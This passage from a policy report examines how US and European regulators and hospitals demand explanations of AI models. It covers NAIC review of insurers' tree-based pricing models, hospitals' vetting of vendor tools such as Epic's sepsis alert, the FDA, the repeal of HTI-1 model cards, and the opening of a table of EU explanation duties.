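The main guidance on pricing models from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is a white paper, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. An NAIC committee approved it in December 2020 (JD Supra), and the NAIC adopted it on April 14, 2021 (Saul Ewing, 2025). It deals mainly with generalized linear models, the industry standard at the time. *Random Forest Models* (Kloese, 2021), a presentation by an NAIC modeling actuary, reported that some companies were already filing tree-based models, and neural networks that score images. NAIC staff had been reviewing these without agreed guidance.

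The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) filled part of that gap for car and home insurance. It lists 80 items in four levels of importance, most of them things a reviewer may request. Reviewers need Level 1 items to begin a review, and usually request Level 4 items only if they have serious concerns.

Many of the basic questions are about the model's size and settings. The insurer gives the number of trees and explains how it chose that number. If a smaller model has a similar error, the reviewer should prefer it. The insurer also gives the maximum depth of the trees (the NAIC considers eight or more splits extremely high) and the learning rate, which limits how much each tree can change the prediction. These numbers help a reviewer judge whether the model has learned chance patterns in the old data that won't recur, but not whether a particular customer's price is fair.

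The insurer provides at least one plot for every variable, showing how it relates to predicted claims, and gives a rational explanation for the relationship. If the insurer has no explanation, the regulator's reviewer may look more closely. For example, the NAIC says that using murder or theft figures to predict wind damage would need such an explanation. It also warns reviewers that partial dependence plots assume the variables are independent. The plots can therefore include impossible customers, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of driving experience, much as SHAP can include impossible borrowers.

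NAMIC, an insurance trade association, objected to the demand for a rational explanation in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, its response to a draft of the white paper. It argued that regulators would be requiring insurers, with no basis in law, to show that every factor was causal or intuitive. The tree appendix is less demanding, since it describes proof of causation as "neither practical nor expected". But insurers can give a plausible story for almost any correlation with claims, so this item is perhaps the easiest to satisfy without real understanding.

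Insurers would find it harder to mislead a reviewer about whether their prices can be reproduced. A reviewer can request 5 to 10 sample records with the model's output for each and instructions for reproducing it. For later audits, the insurer can document the whole model as tree diagrams, if-else statements, or a table of every possible combination of characteristics. With ten characteristics that have ten possible values each, the table would have 10 billion rows. All three formats would describe the model exactly, but a reviewer probably couldn't learn much from reading any of them.

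A premium calculator, which the NAIC suggests for complex models, would be more useful. The reviewer could change the driver's mileage, see that the effect of her age changed too, and ask why. But the calculator is only a Level 3 item, so many reviewers will never request one. The list of variables the insurer tested and rejected is at Level 4, although the NAIC notes that it could reveal that the insurer was interested in something other than the cost of claims.

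The appendix also gives a rare estimate of how much of this work insurers do only for the regulator. The NAIC expects an insurer to already have internal documents covering more than half of the items. About a quarter need a little analysis and another quarter need more, which suggests that a full review of a tree model requires around 20 substantial pieces of extra work. The NAIC had some reason to make the burden sound light, and it gives no cost in hours or dollars. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, the insurer would have paid for most of the explanation anyway.

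### From checking prices to checking management

Rate review does not cover many uses of AI, such as deciding which claims to investigate. The NAIC's executive committee therefore adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, according to Mitchell Williams's summary of the meeting. A model bulletin has no force until a state issues its own version. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had done so (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*).

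Under the bulletin, an insurer keeps a written program for managing its AI systems. Fox Rothschild's *The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has Entered the AI Chat* lists what a regulator may request, including contracts with AI vendors and records of validation, testing and audits. An insurer that buys a model therefore needs a vendor willing to share those records. Silverstein's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* reports that in March 2026 the NAIC was still revising its proposed framework for regulating third-party data and models.

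The NAIC then wrote a questionnaire to help regulators find out what insurers were doing with AI. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing it in March 2026 despite resistance from the industry (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned insurers that states would rely on their powers to examine companies and that taking part could be mandatory.

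In August 2026 the NAIC (2026) prepared version 5.0, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It has four parts, and regulators can pick the ones they need:

- Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems and models by department, and separates GLMs, generative or agentic AI, and other machine learning.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's program for managing AI, either as a narrative or as a checklist.
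- Exhibit C covers each high-risk model, including its limitations, how the insurer tested it and when it last did so.
- Exhibit D lists the data behind the models, from aerial photographs and driving behavior to social media and voice analysis.

Version 5.0 added a question about how the company "ensures explainability and transparency" in AI models that make or recommend decisions. An insurer can answer it in a paragraph, whereas the tree appendix requires a plot and an explanation for every variable. The checklist is similarly weak because insurers answer it with the name and page number of the document that covers each topic, which proves that the document exists but not that anyone acts on it.

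Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described a better test to the NAIC's working group on AI that August. He said that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence, and that a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. When asked what insurers tell him about their controls, he said they most consistently answered that a human is in the loop. He had heard most of this in conversation and had not seen much documentation.

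The NAIC also had to decide whether a GLM counts as AI. According to minutes from February 2026, a participant asked why an earlier draft had dropped the definition of a GLM (NAIC, 2026). Version 5.0 defines GLMs, treats them as machine learning and warns that they too can discriminate unfairly. The warning is correct, because a factor can stand in for race even when it is clearly printed in a table. But counting GLMs as AI means that nearly every insurer has AI models to report, many of which it has already explained in rate filings.

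The timetable allowed for two more drafts and possible adoption at the NAIC's national meeting in November, where the working group met on November 16, according to the NAIC's *2026 Charges*. Adoption would not give regulators new power to refuse a model. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* notes that the supplement is not a product certification, a rating system or a new law. Individual states can go further. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims and would require insurers to be able to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

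### Colorado, New York and Europe

Colorado's insurance rules are separate from the general AI law that will apply to its banks. A 2021 statute bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. The first detailed regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. An insurer must produce an inventory of its data sources and models, written policies, evidence of board oversight, and regular reports to the state. It must also have a process that gives customers enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision.

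Colorado also drafted a testing rule for life insurers in 2023. Insurers do not normally ask applicants their race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices between groups. A large enough gap would lead to further tests to find the variables responsible. This kind of test can detect a problem from the model's outputs without an explanation of the model, but the insurer would need to understand the model to fix the problem.

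New York's Department of Financial Services took a similar approach in a July 2024 circular letter that sets out how it interprets existing law. Before using outside data or AI for underwriting or pricing, an insurer should check whether the system has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate reason and then for a less discriminatory alternative. It should also be able to explain to the regulator how each variable is logically connected to the customer's risk. It must give a refused customer specific reasons and the sources of the information behind them, and it can't use a vendor's trade secrets to excuse a vague answer. If necessary, the insurer should get these explanations from the vendor.

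EU law generally prevents supervisors from requiring insurers to submit their premium scales for approval, so Europe has no equivalent of the American filing. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published an opinion on what national supervisors should expect of insurers' AI. It covers systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, such as car insurance pricing, while the Act itself covers pricing for life and health insurance. Under the opinion, insurers should keep records of their data and models, arrange human oversight, and give a full explanation to supervisors and auditors and a simple one to customers. If they cannot fully explain a model, they can compensate with other safeguards, such as limits on its use. This leaves more room for an opaque model than a skeptical American reviewer would.

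### What insurers pay for readable prices

Akur8, a Paris company that grew out of a startup studio backed by the insurer AXA, offers the most direct evidence that insurers will pay for pricing models they can read. Its software automatically builds generalized linear models and related models, whose factors an actuary can inspect and change. The company raised $120 million in September 2024 and reported more than 250 customers around that time, including AXA, Generali and Munich Re.

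Part of its method is easy to explain. A GLM that treats every age separately might give a 24-year-old a factor of 1.21 and a 25-year-old 1.24, only because a few 25-year-olds had bad luck. A technique called derivative lasso charges the model a penalty for every difference between neighboring factors. It chooses the effects *b* that minimize

prediction error + *λ* Σ |*bⱼ* − *bⱼ*₋₁|

where *j* runs through the ages in order and a larger *λ* makes differences more expensive. Ages 24 and 25 get the same factor unless the claims data give the model a good enough reason to separate them. The table becomes smoother and easier to defend to a reviewer. The NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024), its guidance for GLMs with such penalties, covers derivative lasso by name, which should make these models easier to file.

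Akur8 has advertised that its software cuts modeling time to a tenth, raises predictive power by 10%, and could lower claims as a share of premiums by 2% to 4%. These are marketing figures, and they do not compare its models with unrestricted boosted trees on the same policies. Explanation may have little to do with why insurers buy the software. On $100 million of annual premiums, lowering claims by one percentage point of premiums is worth $1 million a year, so an insurer could justify the purchase even if nobody asked it to explain a price.

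Akur8 found many of its customers in Europe, where no supervisor approves the price table, so the demand for readable models does not come only from American rate review. Those insurers must have their own reasons to want such models, or at least not mind them. With a readable model, their actuaries can adjust a factor by hand when they know that the past is a poor guide, and older pricing systems often accept only tables.

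An insurer can also use a complex model in private and file a simple one. *When Stakes Are High* (2022), by Roel Henckaerts, Katrien Antonio and Marie-Pier Côté, describes a method for doing this. They trained a boosted model, used partial dependence to group values of each variable that had similar effects on its predictions, and fitted a GLM to the groups and important combinations of variables. On six public datasets of insurance claims, the GLM was nearly as accurate as the boosted model. If that holds for insurers' own data, they would lose little accuracy by filing the GLM as a table.

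Filing a table derived from another model is more honest than attaching an explanation to a black box, because the table itself sets the price. A reviewer may still not learn why the insurer chose a particular grouping, because she has not seen the model behind that choice. Filings describe the final model much more clearly than how the insurer arrived at it, so it is hard to know how many insurers work this way.

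Faster approval gives insurers a strong reason to file readable pricing plans. A hypothetical insurer could file either a readable plan that would earn $5 million a year starting immediately, or a boosted model that would earn $5.5 million a year but take reviewers six months longer to accept. After *t* years, the readable plan would have earned 5*t* million dollars and the boosted model 5.5(*t* − 0.5) million. The boosted model would take 5.5 years to catch up, and by then the insurer would probably have replaced either one. The bank in the earlier example had to estimate its chance of a penalty, whereas an insurer in a prior-approval state knows it will earn nothing from a new plan until the reviewer accepts it.

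### What reviewers catch, and how much they can read

Maryland regulators rejected an Allstate car insurance plan as discriminatory. Allstate had calculated new prices for existing customers but proposed to move them toward those prices by different amounts. In *Suckers List* (2020), an investigation for The Markup with Consumer Reports, Maddy Varner and Aaron Sankin analyzed data from the filing on more than 90,000 customers. They found that people who already paid the most would have faced the largest increases, while many who were due a substantial discount would have received almost none of it. They also reported that several other states had allowed Allstate to use similar methods.

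The unfairness in that plan came from how the insurer turned the model's risk estimates into customers' bills, not from the estimates themselves. A reviewer can find such a problem without plots of the model's trees, but she has to compare the estimates with the planned charges. The tree appendix makes this comparison a Level 1 item, under which the insurer explains every adjustment between what the model indicated and what it plans to charge. The filing also let journalists repeat the check years later, which would be nearly impossible with a lender's refusal letters.

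In December 2017, after an investigation, New York restricted car insurers' use of education and occupation in pricing because insurers had not shown convincingly that these factors reflected how people drive. Regulators could question the factors because they were visible. If a boosted model had inferred customers' education from dozens of other variables, regulators might not have known to ask about it.

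Two cases are too few to tell how often review works. Nobody publishes a count of filings refused because regulators could not understand the model, and insurers often withdraw a filing before the state can refuse it. The NAIC's technical reports on models are also confidential.

The available evidence suggests that regulators have limited capacity to review models. Under the 2025 draft manual, NAIC staff would limit their reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states, with some exceptions. A state could send them only two new models a month. The NAIC notes that some states sign up for the service in case their own modeling expert resigns, which suggests that a department may have only one. NAIC staff do not write objections, recommend refusal or test whether a model's variables correlate with unlawful characteristics. The state's own reviewer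 must do this work, sometimes within 30 days.

The NAIC does train state reviewers. Kloese, Yu and Perez (2024), in *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, taught them the main questions to ask about additive and tree-based models. A shared database also lets one state read another's review, so each state does not need an expert to review the same model. But the shortage also affects the newer questionnaire. According to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting (NAIC, 2026), the reason for using one tool for both consumer and financial examinations is a lack of regulatory resources.

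A rate reviewer therefore understands a pricing model when it is a table and she has time to read it. She can predict any price, find a factor based on too few claims and get it changed, which meets all three of this report's tests of understanding. With a boosted model, she can still do some of this using a calculator and sample records, but she relies much more on the insurer to tell her where to look.

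### The reader who can refuse

The insurer pays for the explanation, but the regulator's reviewer can withhold approval the insurer needs. At least until she decides, she has much the same leverage as a buyer who can cancel a contract.

The driver paying $742.50 gets far less. If information in her credit report raised her price, federal law entitles her to an adverse action notice much like the one a borrower receives. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that her price counts as raised only if it is higher than it would have been had the insurer not considered her credit. Under that rule, she gets no notice if her credit score was average and left the price unchanged, even if a better score would have earned her a discount.

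The driver can dispute an error in the report, and unlike a refused borrower she can often go to another insurer. She cannot make the insurer justify the 1.10 for her territory, but the reviewer can. The NAIC's tree appendix includes an item on information to explain large price changes to individual customers, and another on how customers can check and correct outside data about them. Reviewers choose whether to ask about either item, usually before the driver has seen her bill.

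## What hospitals ask for when they buy AI software

Hospitals ask AI vendors many questions, but most of the questions on record are about whether a tool works, not how it reaches its answers. A hospital has more leverage over a vendor than a refused borrower has over a lender, because it pays for the software and can decline to buy it. Its own staff also read any explanations that come with the software, so it would probably insist on them if it found them useful, even if no law required them.

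### From request to contract

Suppose a hospital is considering software that alerts staff to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors treat with early antibiotics. The request for the software usually comes from a clinical sponsor, such as the head of intensive care, who believes some patients get antibiotics too late. She has to persuade the hospital that an alert would help and that her staff have time to respond to it.

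A committee of clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff then considers the request. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes how Stanford does this. Stanford's reviewers simulate how many patients a tool would help with the staff available, project its finances, look for ethical problems and plan how to monitor it. Two of the first six tools they assessed went on to planning and implementation. An accurate model can fail such a review because nobody is free to act on its alerts, and explaining those alerts would not make staff available.

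The hospital also sends the vendor a questionnaire. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, who studies the evidence behind medical AI, suggests in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that buyers ask for the registration number and main endpoint of any trial. He also suggests they ask whether the patients in the validation study resemble their own and which patients the study left out. A hospital could use the answers without knowing anything about how the model works internally.

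Vendors sometimes give hospitals little information about their tools. The California Department of Justice (2026) described an inquiry, begun in August 2022, into how the state's hospitals checked commercial decision tools for racial bias. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and said that vendors kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data but did not report testing whether this reduced bias.

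The department gave no counts, and a hospital answering an attorney general has some reason to blame its vendor. But these hospitals had bought the tools anyway, much like the British financial firms that only partly understood their suppliers' AI.

Next, the hospital tests the model on its own patients' records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports such a test at the University of Michigan's hospital, using a sepsis model from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model rated the first as riskier 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents.

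At the threshold the hospital used, the model would flag 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays and catch 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of the cases it caught. If each alert took a nurse ten minutes, nurses would spend more than six hours on alerts for every patient who might have benefited.

The researchers learned all this without an explanation of the model, but one could have helped them understand the poor result. According to the health news site STAT, the model's inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so some of its correct alerts came after the doctor had started to act. Epic overhauled the model in 2022.

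The last step is the contract. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advise hospitals to bargain over who pays if an error harms a patient, because vendors often try to pass that risk to the buyer. A hospital can also ask for notice of updates and the right to end the contract if performance drops. A promise to explain the model would be harder to enforce, since a court can more easily check whether a vendor met an agreed accuracy figure than whether its explanation was good enough.

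### How explanations rank

The best-known national figures cover whether hospitals test their models. Paige Nong and colleagues, in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. The survey had no question about whether a hospital would reject a model it could not explain. But a hospital that has not checked whether a model is accurate for its own patients seems unlikely to insist on an explanation of the model's output.

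Surveys suggest that explanations are not the main concern. Eric Poon and colleagues surveyed 43 US health systems in late 2024 for *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025). The obstacles cited most often were immature tools (77%), money (47%) and uncertain regulation (40%). In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, physicians considering AI tools rated a channel for feedback (88%), data privacy (87%) and integration with the records system (84%) as very important. Clinicians in the preference studies described earlier put effectiveness first.

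These figures do not directly compare explainability with price or liability. "Immature" might also describe a tool that nobody can explain, although it more naturally describes software that does not yet work well.

The California Department of Justice cites a survey with a more favorable result, conducted by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. CHAI collected more than 150 responses from its members in March 2025, and about 90% rated transparency as important. Support was particularly strong for publishing a model's limitations and the results of bias tests. However, respondents did not have to give up anything for transparency, and some of them sell AI. They also most supported disclosing information about the model in general, rather than the reasons for a single prediction.

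Hospitals have one legal reason to ask what information an AI tool uses. The California Department of Justice notes that federal rules under the Affordable Care Act require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. A hospital can meet this duty with a list of inputs, without knowing how the model combines them.

Hospitals also have less leverage than they first appear to. In the survey that Nong and colleagues analyzed, 79% of hospitals with predictive models got some of them from the vendor of their records system. A hospital can turn down that vendor's sepsis alert, but its threat to leave is not very credible, because replacing the whole records system can cost a large hospital group hundreds of millions of dollars.

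### What the FDA reviews

US rules have required AI vendors to disclose information through two systems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which include software that reads scans. Another federal office certifies electronic health records software and has set disclosure rules for the predictive tools supplied with it. A program that looks for tumors on chest scans normally needs FDA review, while a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital may fall only under the certification rules.

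Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the vendor shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 668 of 691 AI devices took this route. The vendor describes the device and submits test results but does not have to show that anyone understands why a neural network marked a particular spot on a scan.

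The FDA's advice on transparency goes a little further. In nonbinding principles published with British and Canadian regulators in June 2024, the agency defined transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". A device whose logic nobody can describe can therefore still meet the definition. Draft guidance from January 2025, also nonbinding, included a sample model card.

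US law rewards explanation in one case. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. FDA guidance from 2022 suggested that vendors meet this condition by describing in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and any study results. The FDA relaxed parts of this guidance in January 2026. The exemption excludes software that analyzes images. For other vendors, avoiding device review could be worth more than anything a hospital would pay for an explanation.

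The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it does review, but they contain little information. The summaries of 1,012 AI devices authorized up to December 2024 averaged 3.3 out of 17 on a scale of how much they reveal about a model's development and performance. Nearly half mentioned no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. The average rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners issued voluntary principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, and the principles may not have caused the whole increase.

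The score covers only public information. A vendor may have given the FDA much more in confidence, and a hospital can ask for the same documents before it signs a contract. It would often need to, because *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that only 31 of the 691 summaries (4.5%) described the demographics of study participants. Without that information, a hospital cannot tell whether the participants resemble its own patients.

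European buyers face a similar problem. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products sold in Europe, and the products earned between about 6% and 61% of the possible points. All 14 vendors described their product's inputs and outputs, but only five disclosed where the training data came from. The four products without scientific publications scored lowest, so a buyer may learn more from researchers' papers than from a vendor's website. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for many such devices.

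### The 31 source attributes

The certification rule, known as HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which for a time used the longer name ASTP/ONC. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. ASTP/ONC (2025) reported that 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. For the sepsis alert, they would include:

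- who developed and funded the tool, and what its output means;
- the patients, staff and decisions the developer intended it for, and the uses it warns against;
- the input variables, how well the training data represents different groups of patients, and what the developer did about bias;
- the results of tests on the developer's own data and on outside data, and any studies of the effect on patients;
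- how the developer monitors the tool, and how often it updates it.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description directly on the screen, by clicking for more detail, or by following a link. But a nurse could read all 31 attributes without learning why the alert went off for her patient. For several attributes, including outside tests and effects on patients, the vendor could comply by stating that it had no information, though a hospital might still find that statement informative.

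The attributes could still expose some serious mistakes. The California Department of Justice cites *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which examined a tool that hospitals and insurers used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. The tool predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so the tool often passed them over. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

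The tool predicted costs well, so a test of its accuracy at predicting them would have missed the problem. A reader could have noticed the mistake from a card that listed the tool's purpose as finding the sickest patients and its output as predicted cost. This would not have required understanding how the model made its calculations.

### The end of the model card requirement

In December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed the source attributes, which it called the AI model card requirements, and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule would have eliminated 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven more.

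The agency's reasoning was partly political. It cited President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which called for a review of rules issued under President Biden's revoked AI order. But the agency admitted that it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden issued his order.

The agency also argued that nobody was using the cards. Records vendors had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care. The agency had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" a source attribute since early 2025. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

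This is weaker than it sounds, because the agency had no count of how often clinicians used model cards. Elsewhere in the same proposal, it cited vendors' usage figures to show that clinicians used a feature for reconciling medication lists, including Epic's report that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications. Vendors could presumably have recorded how often anyone opened a model card too. But they bore the cost of the cards and told the agency that clinicians had no time for them, so they had little reason to look for evidence of use. It is still quite plausible that few clinicians read the cards.

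The California Department of Justice lists two further reasons: vendors thought it unfair that technology companies outside the certification program could sell similar tools without the same duties, and the agency expected lighter rules to encourage innovation. The department replied that certification influences the whole industry because nearly all hospitals use certified products, and that hard-to-use cards should be improved. It also said providers had told its investigators that they valued clear information from vendors.

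According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the agency was looking for the wrong readers of the cards, because the people who need them work in hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. They seem to be right, since a count of clicks during care would miss a committee that read a card only once, before buying the sepsis alert, even though that reading could decide the purchase.

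ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC cut 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC removed the model card and risk management requirements completely.

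The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the rule in general terms without mentioning model cards. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools inside records systems also fall outside FDA review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal requirement that applies to them.

The projected savings don't show whether the cards were worth their cost. According to Pennic, the whole rule should save $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value, and the cards account for only part of that. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so even if all the savings came from the cards and vendors passed them on in full, a hospital would save about $18,000 a year on average. A card that helped a hospital avoid one bad purchase every few years could easily be worth more, but nobody has published evidence of how often that happened.

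### Whether anyone still wants the cards

A hospital can still require the same information in its contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every update. A large hospital group with its own lawyers and data scientists can do this fairly easily. A small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, whereas under the federal rule it received the same card as everyone else without extra effort.

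Voluntary schemes offer a partial replacement. CHAI publishes a model card that vendors can fill in, and the California Department of Justice reports that it introduced the cards in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente. But CHAI designed the card to fit the HTI-1 attributes, so some early users may have wanted it to help them meet a federal requirement that is about to disappear.

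In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, bias and training. Hospitals need information from vendors to do much of this, but they could follow all of the guidance without being able to explain individual predictions. They would have a much stronger reason to demand the vendor information if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation.

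The health sector has also asked the federal health department for help with AI governance and with evaluating tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). A hospital that can't evaluate a tool itself may find someone else's test results more useful than a card it has to interpret.

The repeal should eventually show how much of the demand was private. Continued distribution of cards for existing tools would be weak evidence, because vendors have already written them and can keep distributing them with little effort. Cards for tools launched in 2027 would be better evidence, because somebody would have to decide that they were worth the work. The number of hospitals that had refused to buy a tool without a card would be better evidence still.

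### Trials as an alternative

Some researchers think hospitals should worry less about explanations and demand better evidence that AI helps patients. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long used treatments such as lithium without knowing exactly how they work, because studies showed they were effective. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, argues that existing methods cannot reliably explain an individual decision and recommends thorough validation instead.

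Very few products have evidence of this kind. AuntMinnie reports that a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched trial registries and medical journals for evidence on 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025 (Cajas Ordóñez and others, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026). The group linked 34 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three devices had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

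Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices were among the 34 devices with registered trials. About one in ten of the other 298 devices had a trial. A search like this can miss trials whose records do not name the product, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall finding. The researchers also acknowledge that the FDA has safety information the public cannot see.

Other evidence suggests that testing matters. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that devices authorized without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled as validated ones. A company that skips clinical studies may also be careless in other ways, which could explain part of the difference, but a buyer would still want to avoid such a company.

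Medical AI can be tested in good trials. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists detected 29% more cancers and their reading workload fell by 44%. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues' *AI-Enabled Electrocardiography Alert Intervention and All-Cause Mortality* (2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of an AI that warned doctors when a patient's electrocardiogram suggested a high risk of death. Among the 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the group with warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the group without. A hospital would learn more from that difference than from a chart of feature attributions.

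The difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients in each of its two groups. If 15% of sepsis patients die and an alert would cut this to 13%, *n* is about 4,700, so the trial needs about 9,400 patients with sepsis.

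AuntMinnie reports that the MIT group proposes prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals. Of the existing trials, 73.5% had fewer than 500 patients. But even a trial with 2,000 sepsis patients could reliably detect a fall in deaths only if it were at least as large as a drop from 15% to about 11%. A very useful alert might save fewer lives than that, and its trial result would look negative or uncertain. Few hospitals could run even the 500-patient study alone, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

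A hospital also cannot learn from a trial that a model is dangerous until the model has been used to treat patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes such a model. In the 1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could stay at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the patient who died as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

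Researchers chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network because a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did survive more often, but only because hospitals had sent many of them straight to intensive care. A hospital that trusted the pattern might have sent asthmatic patients home. The neural network might have learned the same rule, or others that nobody had noticed, so the researchers judged it too risky to use. This is a rare documented case of people in medicine giving up a known amount of accuracy for a model they could read.

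An accuracy test on old records would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the pattern was true of those records. A trial could have revealed it, but only after some asthmatic patients had received less care. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was about as accurate as the neural network, so hospitals may not always have to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

A good trial usually benefits patients more than an explanation does, but an explanation of the whole model is worth having before the trial begins. It can reveal a mistake like the asthma rule and requires only an expert's time. The case for explaining each prediction to clinicians is less clear and depends on whether experiments show that such explanations improve their decisions.

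Most hospitals will have neither a trial nor a full explanation for most of their tools, but they can at least record what the tools do. Nonalgorithmic describes Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which software and then clinicians decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This measures how much human review changes the outcome, though it isn't quite an error rate, since the AI may have left some cases to reviewers only because they were unclear. A hospital could get the equivalent figure for its sepsis alert by recording how often doctors dismiss it and what happens to those patients.

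## What European law requires firms to explain

US hospitals will soon have to negotiate for information that federal rules used to guarantee them. The European Union is instead adding disclosure requirements, though more slowly than it planned, and its rules also cover lenders, insurers and employers.

EU law contains four main duties to explain. Two are in the AI Act of 2024, one is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and one is in the new Consumer Credit Directive.

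| Duty | Who explains | To whom | When it arises | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer (provider) | The firm that uses the system (deployer) | Sale or supply of a high-risk system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for systems in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The firm that uses the system | The person affected | A decision with serious effects that relies on a stand-alone high-risk system | August 2, 2026, on paper |
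| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the use of the personal data | The person whose data it is | A decision based solely on automated processing | May 25, 2018 |
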